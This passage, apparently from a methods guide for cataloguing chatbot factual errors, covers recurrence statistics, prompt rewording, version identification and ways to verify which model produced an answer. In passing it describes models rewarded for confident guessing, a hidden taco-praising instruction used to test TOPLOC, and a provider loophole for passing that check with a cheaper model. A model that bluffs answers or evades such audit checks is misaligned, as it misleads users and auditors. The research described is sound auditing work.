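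with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For seven false answers in 20 runs, the limits are about 18% and 57%. The editor can say that the error is common, but not whether it affects one user in five or more than half of them. More runs help slowly. With 35 false answers in 100 runs the interval is 26% to 45%, and with 140 in 400 it is 30% to 40%.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses the Wilson interval because the simpler textbook formula is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. If none of 20 runs gives 1923, the simpler formula produces an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 runs can't prove that the error never happens.

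Twenty runs without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no error in 20 runs would be $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%. (The Wilson formula gives 16% because it also allows for error in the other direction.) Suzuki applied the same reasoning to the five runs of each prompt in a day. Five identical results rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

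Rare errors need far more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, the editor needs enough runs that $(1-p)^n$ is no more than 0.05:

| True recurrence rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error once |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 4% row fits the invented month in which 400 of 10,000 people were told 1923. At that rate, an editor who tried to confirm their complaints with 20 runs would see no error 44% of the time. The last row matters for popular services, where users might ask a question a million times. An error rate of 0.1% would then produce about 1,000 false answers, yet an editor could easily run the question 500 times without seeing one. Users are likely to report errors this rare long before routine testing finds them. The editor should describe a clean test as "not seen in 20 runs" rather than "fixed".

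Some researchers already record false claims in this way. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) counts how often models claim protective abilities they don't have, using 100 separate sessions for each condition and reporting Wilson intervals. With 100 sessions, ten false claims give an interval of about 6% to 17%, which is narrow enough to separate a fairly rare error from a common one. Averaged over six scenarios, Claude's rate was 10% in one conversation format and 97% in the other, so a rate is of little use without the conditions under which it was measured.

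The editor can sometimes estimate the error rate from a single run, because some providers return a log probability with each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If "23" has a log probability of −1.05 after "It opened in 19", its probability is $e^{-1.05}$, or 35%. Fu and colleagues suggest using single runs in a similar way to estimate how sensitive an answer is to noise. But the model might also begin with "The bridge dates from", and a full rate would have to include every wording that leads to 1923. Commercial services also rarely reveal such probabilities, according to Didenko and colleagues. This method works best for short answers with a fixed form, though the editor can count errors across repeated runs for any answer.

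### Spreading the runs out

The interval assumes that the runs are independent, like coin tosses, but 20 requests sent in the same minute may not be. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports signs that batching, or a change in numerical precision, affected whole groups of answers. If that happens, 20 answers contain less information than 20 independent ones.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such effects over a longer period. They gave one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours, at temperature 1, from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation over time. These rhythms moved the average score by about 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best and worst times. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect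 that providers save computing power at busy times, but they cannot confirm this from their data. They tested only one problem on one model.

A swing of that size hardly matters in a test of 20 runs, where the interval is nearly 40 percentage points wide, but in a test of 400 runs it could well be the largest source of error. Suzuki also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt within each day, but that a few of its labels changed from one day to the next. An editor can easily guard against both problems by sending five requests at each of four times, including one at the weekend.

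The deployment record in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) is a good example of how to document test conditions, and it includes both the model name the researchers requested and the name returned. Its one weakness for measuring a recurrence rate is that all 200 calls to each model took place within three minutes.

Pooling different questions creates a bigger problem. Suppose an editor wants to know how often a chatbot gets the opening dates of bridges wrong, and asks about five bridges 20 times each. The 100 answers cover only five bridges, and a chatbot that gets one bridge's date wrong will tend to get it wrong repeatedly. Didenko and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the total number of runs by $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of runs per question and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to the same question are. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the divisor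 is 10.5, and the 100 answers carry about as much information as ten independent ones. In the Level-k paper, allowing for such grouping typically made the intervals about four times wider. To measure a class of errors, asking about more bridges therefore helps more than asking about the same ones again. The same holds for different wordings of one question, which need separate counts.

### Any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer

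In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong.

In this test, the model gave a wrong answer in all three runs, but it gave any particular wrong answer, such as 3 July, in only one. Three runs are too few to estimate either rate well, but the difference between them matters. If the model were picking dates evenly at random, it would be wrong about 99.7% of the time, yet each wrong date would come up in only about one run in 365. If a catalogue listed only "3 July" as the error, someone who repeated the question 20 times would probably never see that date and would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

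Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess birthdays in this way. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can only know the date if it learned it from its training data. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training then tends to reward a confident guess over "I don't know", because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

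Other questions repeatedly produce the same few wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3. The error rate was again 100%, but this time one of the two wrong numbers must have come up at least five times. That answer is specific and frequent enough for its own entry. For Kalai's birthday, a single entry for the whole question would be better, saying that the model invents a date and giving the three dates as examples.

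An editor should therefore record both rates from the same runs. The results for the Ostrey Bridge, again invented, might look like this:

| Field | Recurrence test for ERR:214 |
|---|---|
| Question | When did the Ostrey Bridge open? |
| Model and route | example-chat-2026-08-20, through the provider's API |
| Settings | Temperature 1 (default); no seed; no system prompt; web search off |
| Times | 09:00 and 21:00 UTC on Monday 5 and Saturday 10 October 2026; five runs each time |
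| Runs | 20, each in a new conversation |
| Answered 1932 (correct) | 12 |
| Answered 1923 (ERR:214) | 7, or 35%; 95% interval 18% to 57% |
| Answered 1935 (ERR:215) | 1, or 5%; 95% interval 1% to 24% |
| Any wrong year | 8, or 40%; 95% interval 22% to 61% |

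## Rewording the question: separating persistent errors from random ones

In the test of ERR:214, a chatbot gave 1923 as the opening year of the Ostrey Bridge in seven of 20 runs. Every run used the same six words, "When did the Ostrey Bridge open?" Many users will type something else, such as asking how old the bridge is or leaving out the capitals. Each variation gives the model different tokens, so it computes different probabilities. The 35% rate applies to the wording tested, and people who ask in other ways may get the error much more or much less often.

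### Building a set of wordings

To tell a persistent error from a random one, an editor can test several wordings that have the same correct answer. The questions in users' transcripts are the best starting point, and the editor can add plain variations. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out useful rules for rewording a factual question. The new version must keep the same correct answer, people, places, times and numbers, and it must not add a condition or a second question.

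These rules exclude "When was the Ostrey Bridge built?", because construction starts years before a bridge opens. They also exclude "Did the Ostrey Bridge open in 1923?", which needs a separate test because it gives the model the false year. "How old is the Ostrey Bridge?" can stay if the editor converts each age to a year. In October 2026, "94 years" is correct and "103 years" repeats the false claim.

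A second person should check the list, especially if a language model wrote it. Yu and colleagues asked graduate students to compare 500 machine-written paraphrases with the original questions. By majority vote, the students judged that only 83% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. An editor who skipped this check could easily record an error when the chatbot had correctly answered a different question.

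The editor should also choose the list of wordings before seeing any answers, because picking the ones that fail would inflate the error rate. Yu and colleagues deliberately sought wordings that fail. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models answer wrongly, and tested them on questions that each model had first answered correctly. On one set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 10% of single paraphrases, and to at least one of five paraphrases for 26% of the questions. Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. Some of the failures may be run-to-run variation, because GPT-5 does not let testers turn sampling off.

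Paraphrases can matter even when they aren't written to cause mistakes, at least for small models. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, on up to eight paraphrases of each question that an ordinary model wrote. Qwen3-8B answered at least one version correctly for 41% of the questions, but every version for only 11%. For another small model, the wordings that caused errors were about as long and as grammatically complex as the harmless ones. An editor therefore can't spot the risky wordings by eye and has to test them.

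### Stable scores and unstable answers

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can hide this problem because they usually report only the share of correct answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, looked at individual questions instead. They ran 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, presenting each question in 10 to 50 versions. For each version, they took the option the model rated most probable, after adjusting for length, rather than sampling an answer, so any change in the answer came from the change in the prompt.

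Ganesh and colleagues used two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of a benchmark's questions on which the model gives different answers to at least two versions.
- **Self-consistency** applies to one question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer.

Ganesh and colleagues called a question "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency was at least 0.8 and "prompt-sensitive" if it was lower. A wrong answer to a prompt-agnostic question is close to what a catalogue would call a persistent error, a false claim that the model repeats across runs and rewordings. They labelled all prompt-sensitive answers "randomness", including those that happened to be correct in the benchmark's default version. In a catalogue, a random error is a false claim that changes or disappears when someone repeats or rewords the question.

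A model's score can stay almost constant while many of its answers change. Llama2-13B-Chat scored 34.84% on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across 20 versions. Yet its ambiguity was 60.54%, meaning that it changed its answer on about three questions in five. The score hardly moved because, in each version, the questions it newly got right roughly balanced those it newly got wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same score, 34.55%, but an ambiguity of only 31.03%, a difference in reliability that a table of scores would not show.

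The kind of error also depended on the questions. Most of the models' errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, were persistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The benchmark's answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were more often random, and many involved numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model variously chose 1, 2, 3 and the correct answer, 4.

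Ganesh and colleagues suggest that persistent errors come from myths, bias or outdated facts in the training data, while random ones come from guessing. Random errors produce contradictory answers, which confuse people and let them pick the answer they like, whereas a persistent error gives everyone the same misinformation. In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, however the options were arranged.

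### A worked example

Suppose the editor runs five wordings of the Ostrey Bridge question 20 times each. All the results are invented, and the first row repeats those from the earlier test.

| Wording | 1923 (false) | 1932 (correct) | Other | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Ostrey Bridge open? | 7 | 12 | 1 | 1932 |
| What year did the Ostrey Bridge open? | 8 | 11 | 1 | 1932 |
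| The Ostrey Bridge opened in which year? | 15 | 5 | 0 | 1923 |
| ostrey bridge opening year | 6 | 13 | 1 | 1932 |
| How old is the Ostrey Bridge? | 2 | 17 | 1 | 1932 |

Self-consistency needs one answer per wording, so the editor takes the most common. If $n_a$ of the $n$ wordings give answer $a$, then

$$SC = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Four wordings give 1932 and one gives 1923, so the self-consistency is $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/(5 \times 4)$, or 0.6. This is below 0.8, so the question is prompt-sensitive. If the chatbot named the same wrong engineer as the bridge's designer under all five wordings, the self-consistency would be 1 and the error would be persistent. But the self-consistency would also be 1 if the chatbot always named the right engineer. It measures only whether the answers agree, so the editor still needs a reference source to check whether they are correct.

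Ten wordings make a fairer test than five. With five, a single different answer puts the score below the 0.8 threshold, whereas nine matching answers out of ten score exactly 0.8. The choice of 0.8 is somewhat arbitrary, though Ganesh and colleagues found similar overall patterns at 0.7 and 0.9.

The single figure also omits how much the error rate varied between wordings. The false year came up under every wording, but at rates from 10% to 75%. An entry should therefore list the count for each wording alongside the self-consistency.

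### How far the results reach

The study by Ganesh and colleagues has several limits. Its models date from 2021 to 2024, and some were barely better than chance on the simplest tests. GPT-J-6B scored 51% on a set of true-or-false statements and changed its answer at least once on every statement. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what a chatbot might say. Some of the Med-HALT questions refer to pictures that the benchmark does not include, so a model can hardly do better than guess.

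The method may also partly explain the contrast between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT. For Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options. For TruthfulQA, they changed only the order of six example questions placed before the real one, whose wording stayed the same. Shuffling the options may well affect a model's answers more. They did use paraphrases on a third benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, where ambiguity was between 37% and 48%, but they did not check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning.

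Newer evidence on frontier models comes from a different kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four similar tasks. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four prompts. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

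Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 tries fails the family. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have got all 16 right only $0.956^{16}$, or 49%, of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated on certain prompts. The pattern is clearer still for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single tries and on 97.9% of prompts when one success in four tries was enough. Extra tries hardly helped, so most of its remaining errors recurred almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed in all six recorded runs, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

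But a model that always failed one prompt often handled the similar ones. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one problem prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, and the other three prompts caused few mistakes. An error that recurs every time a prompt is repeated can therefore still depend on the details of the question, and if another wording makes it disappear, it counts as a random error.

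These results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Prompts in the same family also often have different correct answers, so they are not strictly rewordings.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Testing ten wordings of every question takes a lot of work, and an automatic detector might seem to offer a shortcut. Many detectors look for uncertainty. One well-known method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

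$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The first wording in the table gave shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, so its entropy is about 0.82, which would be a warning. If the chatbot named the same wrong designer in every run, the entropy would be zero, exactly as it would be for a well-known fact.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that stayed the same in every sample from those that varied. They then scored detectors by how often each rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on those that stayed the same.

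Ganesh and colleagues went further and concluded that detectors find consistency rather than correctness, but their results only partly support this. They tested four detectors on three benchmarks, making 12 comparisons. The detectors' average scores differed clearly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of them, but they also differed between right and wrong answers in six. None of those six involved TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent. A detector can therefore help an editor find random errors, but it will tend to miss persistent ones, which most deserve an entry in the catalogue.

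Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly in number. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's models. GPT-6.2 Astra's results do fit it, however. If the trend holds, a growing share of the remaining errors will be repeatable enough to catalogue.

Repeated errors rarely carried over from one model to another. The larger Llama3.1-70B kept making the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Each catalogue entry therefore needs a separate status for every model. A second model can also help to find errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a detector on the second model's internal signals. For one small Llama model, adding these signals raised the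 detector's score on repeated errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. A disagreement between two chatbots is a good reason to look for a reference source, though another chatbot's answer can't serve as one.

### Search, conversation and memory

Web search can correct an error by giving the model an up-to-date source, but the software turns the question into a search, so a slightly different question can bring back different pages. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with a simple search tool that matched words in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Overall, search produced more answers that were consistently correct, but it also turned many persistent errors into random ones.

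In one of their examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct without search mostly gave 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired, with a self-consistency of 0.82. The correct year was 1989. With search, the model corrected itself when a paraphrase of the question brought up a page with the right year, but otherwise still answered 1992. Self-consistency fell to 0.45, although the answers had improved. In another example, the model was mostly right without search, but irrelevant pages sometimes led it to a wrong answer.

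A commercial chatbot's search tool may handle paraphrases better than one that only matches words. But the live web changes from day to day, unlike a fixed copy of Wikipedia. An editor should test with search off and on, report the two rates separately and save the pages the chatbot found.

Search doesn't remove every error either. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, each factual claim needed a citation and failed if the source did not exist or did not support it, so even a true claim failed if its citation was bad. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had an average failure rate of 60% without search and 30% with it. On research questions, search cut its rate of faulty references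 from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported.

The conversation can also affect the error rate. In law, research and medicine, the models made more errors in later answers. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models reading their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. On research questions, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. Most did not, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In programming, error rates fell as the conversation went on, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower questions.

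In the first transcript of ERR:214, the question followed two messages about a weekend in Ostrey. To learn whether those messages affected the answer, the editor can send them again before the question and compare the error rate with the rate in new conversations. Asking several times in one conversation would be a mistake, because after the first "1923" the false year is part of the text the model is responding to.

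Two people can type the same question into a chatbot and send the model different inputs. Some chatbots add stored facts about the user or text from past conversations to the input, and they may also follow standing instructions, such as "keep answers short". An editor can test with memory off and with a few saved sets of instructions, but can't reproduce every user's account, so the entry should state that its rate applies to a fresh account.

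### Which errors need their own entry

A persistent error is the best candidate for its own entry. The claim about Rosa Parks, for example, is specific, a source contradicts it, and anyone can check for it by asking the question in their own words. The entry can begin with the false claim and list the wordings that produced it as evidence.

The year 1923 is less stable, but it still deserves an entry because the same false claim came up under all five wordings. The status line could read "seen under all five wordings, in 10% to 75% of runs". If the claim had appeared under only one wording, the entry's title would have to quote that wording, or readers who asked differently would think the model had improved. A practical test is whether someone who asks 20 times, using a mix of wordings, is likely to see the claim. This requires an average rate of about 14%.

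If a model's false answers to a question keep changing, they belong in a single entry. Examples are the answers one, two and three for the number of tooth lobes, and the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Adam Kalai. If the model gives changing false answers for many medical numbers, one entry can cover the whole class.

Failures of skill, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another, also need an entry for the whole class of error, even when a model makes the same mistake about one picture every time. Few users will upload that picture, but many may ask the model to count objects in other pictures.

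## Establishing which version gave the answer

All the recurrence tests of ERR:214 ran on example-chat-2026-08-20, a snapshot the editor selected through the provider's API. But the user who first reported the error saw it in a phone app that showed only the name "Example Chat". An error rate describes one version of one system, so the editor has to know which version produced each answer, and the name on the screen often doesn't identify it.

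### One name, many models

Some model names identify a snapshot, but others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. Aliases let programmers get each new version without changing their software, but they make record-keeping harder.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the model name deepseek-chat, from V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025, two of them a week apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name to V4-Flash and said it would discontinue the name in July. A catalogue entry that gives only "deepseek-chat" could therefore refer to any of at least eleven models.

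DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so an editor who saved the date of an answer can look up which version gave it. For example, an answer from deepseek-chat on 3 November 2025 came from V3.2-Exp. The log doesn't give the hour of each change, so an answer from the day of a change could have come from either version.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. The name deepseek-v4-flash first referred to a preview version. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview with a retrained model under the same name, and on 10 September it retired that model and began sending requests for it to V4.1 Flash. But *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's identifiers have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, yet each one refers to a fixed snapshot. The only way to know whether a name refers to a fixed model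 is to check the provider's documentation.

Sometimes the documentation doesn't identify the version. OpenAI offers programmers an alias, chat-latest, which points to a recent model from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but does not name the snapshot behind any of them. Snapshots are meant to let users lock in a version, but OpenAI's *chat-latest* page lists only chat-latest itself. An editor can work out which period an answer comes from, but can't test the earlier model.

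These updates can also spoil a test already under way. The editor of ERR:214 ran ten requests on 5 October and ten on 10 October. If the model had been chat-latest, the update on 7 October would have come between the two batches, and the 35% error rate would have been an average over two models. The editor should check the changelog before the first run and after the last, and count errors separately for each version if an update came in between.

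A system's behaviour can also change without a new model. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they received images and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The models' names stayed the same, so if GPT-6 Sol misread a picture on 23 September, readers could tell only from the entry's date that the bug may have been the cause.

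### Routing and system prompts

In a chatbot, the model can change in the middle of a test. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT began switching paying users to GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026 when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone who asked the same question 20 times could have started with one model and finished with the other. An editor who tests through an app should note any message about limits and keep the answers in order, so that a sudden change in the error rate is visible.

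The system prompt can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A catalogue entry that recorded only "Grok" would have mixed answers from before, during and after each incident.

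Pinning a snapshot through the API removes only some of this uncertainty. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider may change its hardware or software behind a pinned name, or quietly serve a compressed copy of the model to save money. They raise compression as a possibility and do not report a case of it. Users can't practically rule it out from a single answer, but statistical tests on many answers can reveal that something has changed.

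### The same weights on different hosts

Many companies serve models that somebody else trained. An endpoint is a specific combination of model, provider and API address, and two endpoints with the same model name can behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall documented several such differences.

Hosts of the same model can differ in numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number in the model. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number. Another host, Groq, serves the same model without disclosing the precision. Lower precision rounds numbers more coarsely, which can change the answer when two possible next tokens are nearly tied.

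By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not use. A question that gets a false answer through OpenAI's API might get a refusal through Azure, so an editor who tested only Azure would miss the error.

Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September. Cohere stopped serving command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Amazon continued for another eleven months. Retirement therefore applies to an endpoint rather than to the model itself, and an entry should say who retired it. An editor who missed the chance to test a model on its developer's API may still find it on another host, but the result should be recorded under that host and counted separately.

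### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out how much outsiders can learn about such changes. It covers nine providers that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. The main scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, with four more for hosts.

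One rater scored all nine providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. For each score, the rater saved the web address, the date and the relevant passage, more than 270 rows in all. A co-author then checked whether this evidence supported the scores, and doubtful cases were settled by consulting the rater's original sources. When every provider scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall also searched for counterexamples.

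The results that matter most to a catalogue of errors are these:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
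| Lets an outsider connect an API answer to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses the dated snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

(The last row has only seven providers because the question did not apply to Cohere and AI21.)

An editor can nearly always record some version name, but often can't tell whether that name always refers to the same version. For chatbots, which most of the public uses, the exact version was missing in every case.

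Even a detailed report on a model may not identify the exact version tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives separate scores for different kinds of harmful request. It calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot was tested. An editor who found an error in gpt-5-2025-08-07 could name that snapshot in the entry, but could not safely quote the card's scores as describing the same model.

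Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some results are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the snapshot in the report. The provider supplies the model name returned with an answer, and no provider in the sample offered a public way to check it.

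The Scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company changed anything in secret. One person did the scoring, and the co-author checked the evidence but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points out of 37, but access to its API was restricted during part of the study. These limitations cast little doubt on the zeros, because a single public counterexample would be enough to overturn one.

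After the study, on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek announced V4.1-Flash-1017 and said that its website and app had also moved to the new version. This is almost exactly the information the Scorecard found missing for chatbots. It helps only if the company provides it with every update, because the app and the API can run different versions. In July, for example, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash in the API but left the app unchanged.

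### From a provider's word to proof

The easiest remedy is for hosts to disclose more details, as Together AI does with numerical precision. This lets an editor compare answers from matching setups, but it doesn't prove how a particular answer was produced, because the host could make a mistake or serve something other than what it disclosed.

A content hash, a checksum of the model's files, is stronger because changing even one bit produces a different hash. Abraham and Bucknall report that the host Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. They found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample. An editor who saves the hash can later request the same version, which chat-latest doesn't allow. But the hash only identifies the files, so a user who can't see inside Replicate's servers still has to trust that the company ran those files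 to produce the answer.

#### Checking a trace of the calculation

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, propose a way to check the run itself. As a model processes text, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. These depend on the weights and on everything in the prompt, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the calculation. The method has three steps:

1. While the model is answering, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens.
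2. The provider packs them into a code of 258 bytes and sends it along with the answer.
3. A checker who has the same weights feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the numbers.

Rounding differs from one computer to another, so TOPLOC doesn't require an exact match. It compares the rough size of each number and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 disagree. It also compares the finer digits. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different hardware and software, at most 28 disagreed, compared with at least 125 for a different model. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response changed at least 67, so TOPLOC rejected those answers too. In these experiments, it never accepted a wrong configuration or rejected a right one.

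Checking is quick because the checker already has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers around the world, reports that checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than writing it. The project could also check a random sample of answers, since the computers' owners wouldn't know which ones would be checked. An auditor could check a commercial provider's answers the same way.

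For a catalogue of errors, however, TOPLOC has a serious loophole. A provider could write the answer with a small, cheap model, then run the finished text through the large one to produce the code. The code would show that the large model had processed the words "It opened in 1923", but the small model would have chosen them. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the loophole and say closing it requires a check on how the provider picked each token. Small changes to the prompt or the weights are also harder to detect, as is a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

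The checker also needs the model's weights. These are available for downloadable models, but for a closed model such as GPT-6, only the company and anyone it trusts with a copy can do the check.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can use cryptography to prove which version gave an answer, without a trusted checker. It first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it then sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A "zero-knowledge" proof also reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can use one for a secret model.

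These proofs were much slower until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that the company tested on a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally.

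By default, FlashProve proves only that one token was the model's most likely choice, and it doesn't check sampling. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that covers every token of an answer, including the random choices, which it ties to a seed that the provider can't pick. This suits recurrence tests better, because they normally run at temperature 1. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents in computing time, or $1.28 for 20 runs. The tradeoff is that the proofs leak information about the weights, so Sable is meant for models that anyone can download. Each proof is also more than 100 megabytes.

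The proofs apply to a modified model, which is now a harder problem than price for a small catalogue. To avoid differences in rounding, both systems replace the model's decimals with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the two versions could easily make different factual errors. If a provider served the original to the public and the whole-number version to auditors, a proven answer would be weak evidence of what the public saw.

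*Maverick* offers a less demanding alternative in which the user's computer checks the provider's calculations as they arrive. For the same Llama 4 model, the user needs to store only 3.3 gigabytes, compared with about 400 for the model's weights.

Another option is to use chips that can sign a certificate stating exactly which code is running, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Users can check the certificate before they send a question, and auditors can use public logs to look up later what ran on a given day. This is far less work than a cryptographic proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and the code has to check that it has loaded the right weights. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, so certificates may well reach popular chatbots before cryptographic proofs do.

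All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. For a chatbot, a proof would also have to cover the hidden system prompt and any search results, because they are part of the model's input. A proof about the weights alone could not show whether "1923" came from the model or from a web page.

### When the version is unknown

For now, most entries will rest on the provider's word, and many won't have even that. The model field should show where the information came from, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a fact:

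| What the editor has | What to write |
|---|---|
| An API answer with a snapshot identifier | "example-chat-2026-08-20, as returned by the provider" |
| An answer from an alias whose versions the provider names | "deepseek-chat on 3 November 2025; V3.2-Exp according to DeepSeek" |
| An answer from an alias whose versions the provider doesn't name | "chat-latest on 1 September 2026; snapshot not disclosed; between the updates of 6 August and 7 October" |
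| A chatbot answer | "Example Chat on 1 October 2026, 19:42 UTC; free account; version not shown" |
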